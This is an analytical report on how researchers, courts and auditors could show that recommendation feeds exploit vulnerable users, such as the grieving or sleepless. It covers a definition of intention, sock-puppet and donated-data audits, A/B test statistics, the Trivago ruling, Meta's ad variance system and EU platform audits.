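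Their definition of intention concerns the reason for a choice. A system intends an outcome if it would have found some other action just as good, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Someone who waters her plants intends them to grow, because she wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway. In symbols, let *U*(*a*) be the expected score from action *a*, and let *U*(*a*′ | *o*) be the expected score from an alternative *a*′ if outcome *o* were guaranteed to follow it as well. In the simplest case, a system that chooses *a* intends *o* if, for some alternative,

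*U*(*a*′) < *U*(*a*), but *U*(*a*′ | *o*) ≥ *U*(*a*).

For the grieving user, *a* is the distressing selection, *a*′ is the ordinary one and *o* is low mood. Ordinary videos score 30 and distressing ones score 90. If her mood were certain to fall whatever she watched, ordinary videos would score 30 + 70 = 100, and the feed would no longer select the distressing ones. By this definition, the feed intends to lower her mood.

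Suppose instead that distressing videos hold her for 90 minutes because she is looking for other people's accounts of loss. Her mood still falls just as far, but it has no effect on how long she watches. If her mood were going to be low whatever she watched, ordinary videos would still score only 30, so the feed would still choose the distressing ones. The fall in her mood is now a side effect. An outside observer could not tell the two feeds apart, because the same user watches the same videos for the same 90 minutes and feels equally bad. The test distinguishes them by whether the system would still act this way if the result no longer depended on the action.

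Ward and colleagues have a fuller definition that covers agents with several reasons for one act, such as a donor who wants to help people, impress friends and save tax. Under this definition, an agent can also intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. A feed could therefore intend low mood in grieving users but no one else, which would be close to the dependence link in the working definition of exploitation.

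The definition is still narrower than some legal ones. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Under the definition, he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if her car were going to be destroyed anyway. American tort law would treat him as intending both.

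The side-effect feed might also fully meet the working definition of exploitation. It chooses videos based on signs of the user's grief, gains an hour of watch time and leaves her worse off than ordinary videos would have. A law that required an intention to lower her mood would not cover it. If intention in this sense has a place in law, it is better suited to deciding how serious the exploitation was than whether it occurred.

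Applying the test to a working feed is difficult. Nobody can guarantee a real person's low mood, and it would be wrong to try. Researchers could instead train a copy of the feed on simulated users whose mood no longer depends on the videos, and see whether it still learns to choose distressing ones. The simulated users would have to react as real ones do, and the copy would have to keep learning. A frozen copy couldn't adapt, so it would behave as before, and the test would wrongly classify the low mood as a side effect. Ward and colleagues prove that observing behaviour gives the same answer as their definition only if the system chooses the best action under every such change and alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real feeds may not come close to meeting these conditions.

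### What a model's internals could add

Looking inside the model might avoid some of these difficulties. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes a conversation. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact about the user from these activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used probes to read an open chatbot model's internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Altering those estimates directly changed the chatbot's answers.

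These two results are different kinds of evidence. A successful probe shows that information about a trait is present in the model, or *encoded*. This is often unremarkable, since someone who writes about a funeral is probably grieving, and any model that processes the message well is likely to retain that information. Finding it there doesn't prove that it affects the reply, just as finding a customer's date of birth in a bank's files doesn't prove that the bank discriminates by age.

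To show that the model *uses* the trait, researchers have to change the internal signal for it while keeping the conversation the same. If the chatbot encourages a user to gamble when the signal for loneliness is high and stops when they turn it down, that is direct evidence that it uses the trait. It is not yet evidence of exploitation, because a model can also use a trait for the user's benefit, as when a chatbot detects a child and chooses simpler words. Researchers have to prove gain and harm separately, because this kind of intervention doesn't measure them.

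The method can also produce false positives and false negatives. Traits such as education and income are correlated, so an attempt to alter one may change the other. A large alteration can push the model into a state that no real conversation would produce, where its behaviour may mean little. Researchers can miss dependence by looking for the wrong signal. In Williams and colleagues' experiment with users who liked red or blue, for example, a search for a signal of gullibility might well find nothing, because the signal that mattered was a favourite colour. Similarly, a recommender may have no internal representation of grief, only a numerical profile shared by people who linger on certain videos after midnight.

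Investigators should therefore start from the harmful behaviour, find the internal signals that change it, and only then ask which users have those signals. If a company's engineers do this and find the signals are common among bereaved people, their finding also puts the company on notice.

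## Which measurements can tell exploitation from ordinary personalisation?

Outside investigators can rarely inspect a company's model, so most study what a feed shows people and what happens to them afterwards. They use fake accounts, viewing histories that users donate, and experiments on real users. Companies also run their own experiments. Each method can establish some of the three links in the working definition of exploitation, but none of the main studies so far establishes all of them.

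| Method | Dependence | Gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Yes, for any signal the accounts vary | No | No, because no real person is watching |
| Donated viewing histories | Suggestive | Suggestive | Only if donors also report on their health |
| Experiments on users | Only if they vary a sign of vulnerability | Yes, if researchers record use | Yes |
| Company A/B tests | Only if they vary a sign of vulnerability | Yes | Only if the company measures well-being |

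### Fake accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the platform recommends. They control nearly everything the platform can learn about each account, so if accounts with different scripts consistently receive different videos, the scripts are the likely cause.

The human rights organisation Amnesty International has tested TikTok this way twice. Its *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) used 40 automated accounts registered as 13-year-olds in the United States and Kenya, and analysed 31 of them. Each account ran for just under an hour a day for ten days, rewatching videos on its assigned themes and skipping the rest. The researchers reviewed 540 of the recommended videos by hand. The share they considered potentially harmful rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth. Accounts with an interest in mental health received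 roughly ten times as many such videos as accounts without one.

For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher in France ran three accounts by hand, watching sad videos twice and skipping everything else. Within three hours of use, all three accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. The team then copied portions of one account's viewing history, of varying lengths, onto new accounts, waited half an hour, and collected 201 recommendations from each without sending any further signals. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the copied history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% were. The effect was weaker for videos about self-harm.

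TikTok said that the 2025 experiment was "designed to reach a predetermined result" and ignored how real people use the app, according to Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds*. That objection is partly fair, since few teenagers rewatch every sad video and skip all the others, and Amnesty doesn't claim that its accounts were fully representative. TikTok also said that 95% of what the automated accounts saw had nothing to do with self-harm, but at that rate a teenager who watches 200 videos in an evening would still see ten about self-harm.

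A more serious limitation is that neither test compared sadness with an ordinary interest. If watching a few baking videos would also have doubled an account's share of baking videos, the feed was treating sadness like any other interest. The tests show that the feed responds strongly to what an account watches, but not that it responds to vulnerability.

### Donated viewing histories

Real users' viewing histories can supply the missing comparison. Nearly 900 TikTok users in the United States gave theirs to The Washington Post, which sorted 14.8 million videos by topic. The newspaper counted similar videos among the 50 before and the 50 after each mental health video, separately for videos that users watched and videos they skipped. Users had to skip 2.2 mental health videos to undo the effect of watching one in full, but only 1.3 for cats or politics, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's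 *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025).

TikTok called the method incomplete and said that it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". There could also be an innocent explanation. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the newspaper on related research, suggested that people may want mental health videos only sometimes. If so, it would make sense for the feed not to drop the topic after one skip. Another researcher, Stevie Chancellor, suggested that users who see many such videos might stay longer or spend more money. TikTok would gain from that, but the histories can't show how long the same people would have stayed with a different feed.

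They can't show whether the feed is harmful either. Amy Russell, one of the users in the article, sought an ADHD diagnosis after two years of seeing TikTok videos about the condition, and says treatment changed her life for the better. Now she can't get rid of the videos, which she finds increasingly untrustworthy. The same feed may have helped her before it started to bother her.

Researchers can learn more from donated data when they also know which donors are vulnerable. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reviews an earlier study that analysed over a million donated videos. Users with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting videos, for example by liking them, but were much more likely to receive them. This counts against the idea that they received more of these videos simply because they engaged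 with them more, but doesn't rule it out, because they may have watched them for longer without liking them.

In the same study, users with eating disorders found it much harder to stop using TikTok than the healthy comparison group did, yet both groups used it about as much. The study therefore gives no sign that TikTok gained usage. This comparison is crude, because the users with eating disorders might have used TikTok less with a different feed.

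### Experiments on real users

To find out what a feed does to people, researchers have to give similar people different feeds. If they assign the feeds at random, the groups should differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the feed.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen volunteers chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election. These volunteers spent much less time on the platforms, which is direct evidence that the usual ranking raises use. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. The study was about politics rather than mental health, so it does not show how the extra time on the usual feeds affected vulnerable users.

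Researchers can also re-rank a feed without the platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 volunteers install a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for ten days. Moving hostile political posts up or down changed how people felt about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Researchers could use the same technique to move videos about loss down the feeds of bereaved volunteers, and track their sleep. But an extension can only reorder what the platform has already sent, and it doesn't work in the phone apps, where most late-night viewing probably happens.

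In Project Mercury, Meta's best-known internal study of this kind, researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook. The project began in 2019 and was meant to cover polarisation, news habits, social life and well-being, according to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The results came out in a lawsuit that US school districts have brought against several platforms.

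The districts allege that Meta then stopped the research and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One employee privately insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta says it ended the work because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*.

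Meta's internal objection deserves an answer because there is no placebo for quitting Facebook. Everyone who gives it up for a week knows they have done so, and people who have read that it causes misery may expect to feel better and say that they do. Even if the result is sound, it comes from comparing Facebook use with no Facebook at all, so, like Ward's figures in New Mexico, it can't isolate the effect of the ranking. It also provides no evidence about dependence.

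### How an average can hide the harm

A company can avoid the placebo problem with an A/B test, in which it changes the ranking for some users without telling users which version they have. Platforms routinely use these tests to choose between designs. The tests measure gain very precisely, but they measure harm only if the company records something about well-being, and even then an average over all users can hide the harm.

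Suppose a platform tests a new ranking on 100,000 users and keeps the old ranking for another 100,000. In each group, 2% of users are vulnerable. The new ranking raises the share of vulnerable users who suffer some harm, such as serious sleep loss, from 5% to 9%. The share stays at 1% for everyone else.

To judge whether such a difference could be luck, statisticians divide it by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. With *n* users in each group and harm rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the result is

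*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

By convention, a *z* above about 2 (or below −2) counts as statistically significant. If the ranking had no effect, luck would produce a value that extreme about one time in 20.

| Users | Number in each group | Harmed under old ranking | Harmed under new ranking | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1,080 | 1,160 | 1.7 |
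| Vulnerable users | 2,000 | 100 | 180 | 5.0 |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | 980 | 980 | 0 |

An analyst who looks only at the average finds a *z* of 1.7 and reports no significant harm. Among vulnerable users alone, the same 80 extra cases give a *z* of about 5, which would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The effect is hard to detect in the average because the 980 cases among everyone else add chance variation.

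The average could even improve slightly. If the new ranking also reduced harm among everyone else from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent 98 cases while causing 80.

Examining more groups separately increases the risk of false positives. If an analyst tests 20 separate groups in which the ranking has no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An analyst who searches by age, city, phone model and bedtime will almost certainly find some group that seems to be harmed. A company could dismiss that finding as a fluke, often correctly.

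Researchers can answer this objection by writing down, before the test begins, which users they consider vulnerable, what they will count as harm and how long the test will run. They can also demand stronger evidence when they examine more groups, commonly by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of groups. In the example, the result for vulnerable users would still meet this stricter threshold even if the analyst had searched 10,000 groups.

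A smaller test would be less clear. With 10,000 users on each ranking, each group would have 200 vulnerable users, and harm would rise from about 10 cases to 18. That gives a *z* of only 1.6, so a company that finds nothing in a small test has not shown that its feed is safe.

Researchers who name groups in advance can miss a vulnerable group that the optimizer has found. To look for such groups, they can split the data at random, search one half freely, and test whatever they find on the other half. In the example, each half would still give a *z* of about 3.5 for vulnerable users.

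### Why unequal harm is not yet exploitation

Even a *z* of 5 would not prove that the ranking exploited anyone. If it showed everyone the same upsetting videos and only depressed people suffered, the harm could be accidental, as with the hospital drama clip.

Another possibility is that vulnerable users look for the content themselves. Suppose the new ranking gives more weight to searches. Bereaved people who search for videos about loss then receive more of them and sleep badly, while bakers who search for bread videos sleep well, even though the feed follows the same rule for both groups. An investigator would need evidence that the feed did more than give people what they asked for to call this exploitation.

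An investigator therefore has to find out how changing the sign of vulnerability would have changed the ranking. Two experts disagreed about this kind of question in an Australian court, although the case concerned hotel prices.

### Two experts on one algorithm

Trivago runs a website that compares hotel prices. For each hotel, it displayed one offer in large green type, which suggested that this was the best deal. Booking sites paid Trivago whenever someone clicked on their offers. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago for misleading consumers.

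In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), Trivago called none of its employees as witnesses. Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia relied heavily on two experts who had analysed Trivago's algorithm using data for four cities on three dates. The experts agreed that it had highlighted a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings, and that when a more expensive offer beat the cheapest one, the main reason was a difference in what the booking sites paid Trivago. They disagreed about how much price and payment each mattered to the selection overall.

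Victor Bajanov, the ACCC's expert, trained a statistical model to predict which offers had won. The booking site's payment accounted for 53% to 59% of the model's predictive power, and the price of the room for about 1%. David Parkes, Trivago's expert, changed the prices and payments and recorded how often a different offer won. By his method, price was the most important factor, at 46% to 60%, and payment came second, at 34% to 45%.

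Parkes explained the gap with an analogy about flats in his neighbourhood. Price matters so much to renters there that nobody visits an overpriced flat, so landlords all charge about the same rent. Someone who studied which flats people chose might wrongly conclude that natural light matters and price doesn't.

The experts agreed that each method was valid for its own question. Bajanov explained the choices the algorithm had made, while Parkes tested what it would do if the inputs changed. Moshinsky didn't have to choose between the methods, because the payment was a very significant factor under both. He found that Trivago had misled consumers. Trivago later lost its appeal (*Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*) and had to pay A$44.7 million in penalties (*Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*).

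The absence of witnesses hurt Trivago. It had told the regulator that one of the algorithm's inputs reflected the quality of a booking site's web page. Moshinsky refused to accept this without evidence from someone who knew how the input worked. He also rejected Parkes's suggestion that high payments indicated better offers, because neither expert could see how booking sites decided what to pay.

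In a case about the midnight feed, Bajanov's method could mislead in the way Parkes described. If nearly everyone who lingers on videos about loss also opens the app after midnight, a model of past recommendations can't show which of these signals the feed is using. Changing one signal at a time can show this, but it would be harder than in *Trivago*, where the algorithm combined a short list of known inputs into one score. A feed may combine thousands of signals in ways that nobody has written down.

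### Changing only the signal

The most direct test of exploitation changes the sign of vulnerability, keeps the user's expressed interests the same, and records whether the feed's behaviour and the objective change. For the midnight feed it could work like this:

1. Investigators copy the profiles of users who show signs of sleeplessness. In each copy they alter only those signs, for example by moving the viewing from 2 a.m. to 2 p.m. They leave the user's searches, follows and chosen topics alone.
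2. They ask the recommender to select videos for both versions of each profile. If it consistently selects more distressing videos for the sleepless version, its behaviour depends on those signs. Nobody has to watch the videos.
3. They randomly divide consenting users who show these signs into two groups. One keeps the usual feed. The other gets a feed that receives neutral values in place of the signs. A difference in watch time measures the gain.
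4. They compare sleep, mood and failed attempts to stop watching in the same two groups. This measures the harm.

Suppose the usual feed selects 12 distressing videos in every 40 and the altered one selects four. People watch for 90 minutes with the usual feed and 50 with the altered one, and 9% suffer serious sleep loss with the usual feed, compared with 5% with the altered one. All three links would then hold. If the selection changed but watch time didn't, the results would show dependence but no gain. If people watched for longer and slept better with the usual feed, it would be more like the one that plays piano music to insomniacs.

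The closest published attempt is *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, which ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026 and recorded 8,727 recommendations. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half searched for ones such as "depression help". After that, some accounts in each half watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than other videos, some did the opposite, and some watched everything briefly.

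Viewing behaviour had the largest effect on how many mental health videos the accounts were recommended. These videos made up about 45% of recommendations for accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% for those that avoided them and 16–20% for those that watched everything briefly. The wording of the search hardly changed these shares, but it did change the mix. Among accounts that lingered, those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones, while the reverse was true for those that had asked for help.

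These accounts followed the same viewing rule, so the difference is some evidence that the feed responds to distress. The evidence is weak because each combination had only five accounts and the software that labelled the videos was only moderately accurate. A search is also a request, as well as a sign of distress, since someone who types "I feel depressed and lonely" may want to hear from others who feel the same.

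*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* mainly criticises TikTok for not being sensitive enough to what people need, whereas exploitation requires a system to be sensitive to vulnerability. The paper cites an earlier audit in which accounts registered as under 18 received harmful content at nearly the same rate as adult accounts. That suggests poor protection for children, but if registered age makes almost no difference, the feed is probably not exploiting that signal.

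### What the test can miss

Some signals reflect both an interest and a vulnerability. Lingering on a video about loss may mean that someone wants more videos like it, or that she can't look away. Investigators may miss exploitation that works through this signal if they keep it fixed, but if they change it, they may mistake an ordinary response to an interest for exploitation.

One solution is to look at cases where people's behaviour conflicts with what they say they want. Investigators could ask users who linger on baking videos and bereaved users who linger on videos about loss to press "not interested" on those videos. If the feed stops showing baking videos to the first group but keeps showing videos about loss to the second, it is treating them differently even though they made the same request. The European Commission's preliminary finding is that TikTok gives viewing time priority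 over this button, but the comparison also needs to test whether that priority is stronger for some topics or users than for others.

Proxies can also make the test miss a real effect. If a feed can detect sleeplessness from slow scrolling and repeated app openings, changing the recorded time may have no effect even though the feed is responding to sleeplessness. Investigators should therefore change related signals together as well as one at a time. They should also test the recommender people are using, without retraining it first, because a retrained version might learn new proxies, as in the two-feed example where the company deleted a data field. Retraining is useful later, to check whether a proposed remedy works.

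### Against what baseline?

Suppose 9% of vulnerable users suffer serious sleep loss with the usual feed, 5% with the altered feed, 7% with a chronological feed, 3% with no feed and 11% with random videos. A claimant would choose no feed as the baseline and say that the usual feed triples the harm, while the company would choose random videos and say that its feed protects people.

A comparison with no feed tests whether people would be better off without the platform, as Project Mercury did. A chronological feed tests the effect of ranking as a whole, including its benefits, such as filtering out spam. The altered feed is the best baseline for exploitation because it removes only the response to vulnerability. In this example, that response accounts for four percentage points of the harm.

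This baseline can't show the effects of autoplay and endless scrolling, because those features would be the same in both versions, so a feed could pass the test and still keep everyone awake. Investigators need to choose the baseline before they see the results, or each side will pick the one that suits it.

### Finding vulnerable users lawfully

Comparing vulnerable users with others requires knowing who is vulnerable. In the EU, answers to a questionnaire about depression are health data, and researchers normally need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use them. A company can't easily avoid this requirement by inferring depression from behaviour, since the Court of Justice has treated data that reveal a protected trait as protected data.

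Volunteers could instead give their questionnaire answers to an independent research team, and the company would supply the team with coded records of what each volunteer had watched. The team would link the two and publish results only for groups. The company should never receive individual scores, because an optimizer could learn to use them. The results would still depend on who volunteers, and people in the worst condition may be the least likely to do so.

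The measure doesn't have to be perfect. The imprecise proxy from the two-feed example picks out 80% of vulnerable users and 1% of the rest. In the A/B test above, the users it picks out would show a *z* of about 4.2, which is still very strong evidence. If signs that don't reveal anyone's health can identify a group this well, researchers may be able to detect unequal harm without asking anyone about their illness.

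Researchers can measure harm better by tracking sleep or failed attempts to stop using the feed than by asking people whether it manipulated them. Carroll and colleagues point out that being asked can make people more likely to say yes, and that people may be mistaken about how the system works.

### Is it right to run such a trial?

An experiment on real people could harm them, a risk that using fake accounts avoids. In 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of about 689,000 users' feeds for a week without asking their permission for the experiment. When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), many critics objected that the participants had not given informed consent.

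Researchers testing the midnight feed should ask participants for consent, but needn't tell them which version they will get. They can say that the order of videos may change for some participants and that they will explain the details afterwards. For children, they would also need a parent's permission. They should exclude anyone at immediate risk of suicide and make sure the others can get help.

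Giving grieving people a harmful feed to measure the damage would be wrong. But if a platform already uses such a feed, the trial can remove the suspected cause of harm from half the volunteers' feeds and leave the rest unchanged. An independent committee can check the results during the trial and end it early if the difference between the groups becomes clear. The researchers should set the threshold for stopping beforehand, because repeated checks, like repeated searches through subgroups, make a false alarm more likely.

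People may still object to leaving the other half with a feed that researchers suspect is hurting them. The objection is strongest for children and gets stronger as evidence of harm builds up. If that evidence is good, a platform should change the feed for everyone. If there is real doubt, refusing to run the trial doesn't protect the volunteers in the comparison group, who would have had the same feed anyway. Companies also run A/B tests on vulnerable people all the time, usually without a committee, a stopping rule or any measure of harm.

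## What do existing audits measure, and what standard could they apply?

None of the main audits of large platforms measures whether a feed exploits vulnerable people. The closest precedent is a settlement over housing adverts on Facebook, which set numerical limits on how far a learned system could favour one group over another. The EU's yearly audits have no such limits. The auditor in Meta's 2026 settlement with the American states has stronger powers but a narrow task.

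### Skewed adverts that no advertiser asked for

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to find out who would see them. They gave adverts for different jobs the same target audience and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience that saw the adverts was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

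Part of the skew came from competition between advertisers. The same advert's audience was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one. Facebook's predictions about who would find an advert relevant also contributed. To isolate them, the researchers made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could read the image. Delivery still differed depending on whether the hidden picture was stereotypically male or female. Viewers couldn't have reacted to the hidden picture, so Facebook had probably classified it automatically.

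Here too, a system learned to treat groups differently because doing so raised its objective, and the advertisers hadn't asked for it. This isn't exploitation under the working definition, because being a woman or being Black is not a vulnerability.

### The variance reduction system

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta for discrimination in housing adverts, and the two settled within a week. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta also agreed to build a "variance reduction system", which it later voluntarily extended to adverts for jobs and credit.

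Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system measures skew. It starts with the users who fit an advertiser's targeting choices. A group's *eligible ratio* is its share of all the adverts, from any advertiser, that these users saw in the past 30 days. Its *delivery ratio* is its share of the times Meta showed this particular advert. The advert's variance, which is not the variance of ordinary statistics, is half the sum of the gaps:

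variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but an advert goes to men 40% of the time and to women 60%. Its variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, meaning a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio. While the advert runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to reduce it. Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

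The settlement doesn't require every advert to stay within a limit. It sets targets for the share of housing adverts whose variance is at most 10% or 5%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for May to August 2024:

| Variance limit | Target, adverts shown at least 300 times | Result | Target, adverts shown more than 1,000 times | Result |
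|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse reported that, among adverts shown at least 300 times, the share within the 5% limit for race had risen from 58.8% in late 2023. More than a third of these adverts were still outside that limit.

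The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Neither side appears to have announced an extension by early December, so the targets probably no longer bind Meta.

### How to meet the targets without helping anyone

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) called the first successful verification another step towards fairness and equity in its advertising. Imana and colleagues ran the same adverts with and without Meta's system and confirmed that it reduces variance. But it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers tested an alternative, based on splitting an advert's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

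The targets also have loopholes. They count showings instead of people. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that Meta could show an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero. Meta could also comply by "levelling down", or showing an advert less to the favoured group without showing it more to anyone else.

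Another loophole is that every advert counts equally, however many people see it. Suppose Meta runs 920 housing adverts that it shows 2,000 times each and 80 that it shows a million times each. If only the 920 are within the 10% limit for sex, Meta meets its target because 92% of adverts comply, but those 920 make up about 2% of all showings. Imana and colleagues show that the terms allow this, not that Meta has done it.

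The baseline can also hide inequality. If men receive 60% of all the adverts that eligible users see, an advert that goes to men 60% of the time has no variance, even if half of the eligible users are women. Ebadolahi recommends setting goals that don't depend on how the platform delivered adverts in the past.

Guidehouse could do little about any of this. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent. The agreement obliges Meta to provide any information needed to verify compliance, but Guidehouse has worked from totals that Meta supplies for each advert. It recalculated the percentages and found no difference from Meta's. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right. Imana and colleagues suggest that a reviewer also buy test adverts, as they did.

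### What Europe's auditors check

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Under the rules, the evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but auditors decide how much testing of a recommender this takes.

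Nineteen companies published the first round of DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in depth, especially those from recommenders. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* adds that the results depend on which firm does the audit and how it defines key terms.

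Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, all by the accounting firm EY, with the one on TikTok by its competitor KPMG. They looked at three sets of rules:

| | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users change how the recommender works? | Auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Auditors checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Auditors couldn't get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period |
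| Does the platform protect minors? | Auditors said it sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Auditors accepted the age that users state | Auditors gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
| Do adverts avoid sensitive data? | Advertisers can't select sensitive categories | Contracts make advertisers responsible for the data they use | Software blocks adverts that use forbidden keywords |

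These auditors are often criticised for checking procedures instead of effects, and for adverts the criticism is largely right. All three methods could miss a system that has learned to find people with depression from their viewing habits, because no advertiser would have to select or type "depression". The criticism is less fair for the recommender settings. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed without profiling, so auditors have to check that the option exists, and EY did test whether YouTube's settings changed its recommendations. But the published report doesn't give the size of the change, so readers can't tell whether the settings replaced one video in 100 or most of them.

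Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. But the methods come from financial auditing, where an approval process that works in March normally still works in June, while a recommender may have been retrained several times by then. A platform's own explanations can also mislead auditors. In an earlier study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

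Platforms also have a reason to prefer uncritical auditors. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors reached negative conclusions about TikTok where they admitted they couldn't test something, but positive conclusions about YouTube for claims without published figures. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its competitors, including on matters the Commission was already investigating. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X then hired a different firm, BDO.

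KPMG (2026) reports that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These changes could reflect better compliance by the platforms or more lenient auditing, and KPMG is one of the auditors. The firm also notes that Commission investigations still limit the auditors' overall conclusions. If auditors draw no conclusions wherever the Commission is investigating, their reports will be least informative about the feeds that cause the most concern.

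### The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states

The auditor in the August 2026 settlement can examine Meta much more closely. Section III of the agreement gives the auditor access to Meta's raw data and the power to set the methods and metrics, protects employees who speak to the auditor, and provides for five reports. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that the auditor will work with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general. New Mexico's court order against Meta does not include such an auditor.

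Guidehouse did not have raw data and could not choose the metric. Raw data can matter a great deal because a company's own totals may be disputed. *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge ordered Meta to provide updated figures for the time users spend on Instagram and Facebook, after the states argued that Meta had skewed its figures downward.

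The auditor's task is still limited. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond reaches landmark settlement with Meta* says that the auditor would assess both the "implementation and efficacy" of the new features. But under Section III, the auditor reviews only whether Meta complies with the agreed terms, not past events. The auditor could confirm that Instagram shuts teenagers out at midnight without examining whether the feed responds to their sadness earlier in the evening, or what it did to them in 2023. The terms do not cover bereaved adults. The auditor's work also lasts only five years, while most of Meta's obligations last ten.

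Other researchers may be able to ask the broader questions. Bracy reports in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* that the settlement will set up an independent research foundation, and that Meta will supply it with data from users who consent.

### An illustrative standard for exploitation

Auditors can report whether a feed passes or fails only after somebody has decided what counts as failing. A standard for exploitation has to specify which groups to protect, what to compare them with, how large a gap to allow, how often to test and what the platform must do if it fails. The rules below illustrate such a standard for the midnight feed. No regulator has proposed these rules, and the numbers in them are invented.

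| Decision | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Groups | Volunteers whose questionnaire answers indicate depression, insomnia, recent bereavement or compulsive use, with teenagers and adults tested separately |
| Baseline | The same feed with neutral values in place of the signs of vulnerability |
| Exposure limit | On average, at most 2 more distressing videos per 100 than the baseline selects, and at most 1% of a group may get 10 or more extra |
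| Harm limit | Serious sleep loss at most 2 percentage points more common than with the baseline |
| Testing | Exposure every week and before every major model update, harm every year |
| Duty to act | If the feed fails the exposure test two weeks running, or fails the harm test, all users get the baseline feed within seven days |

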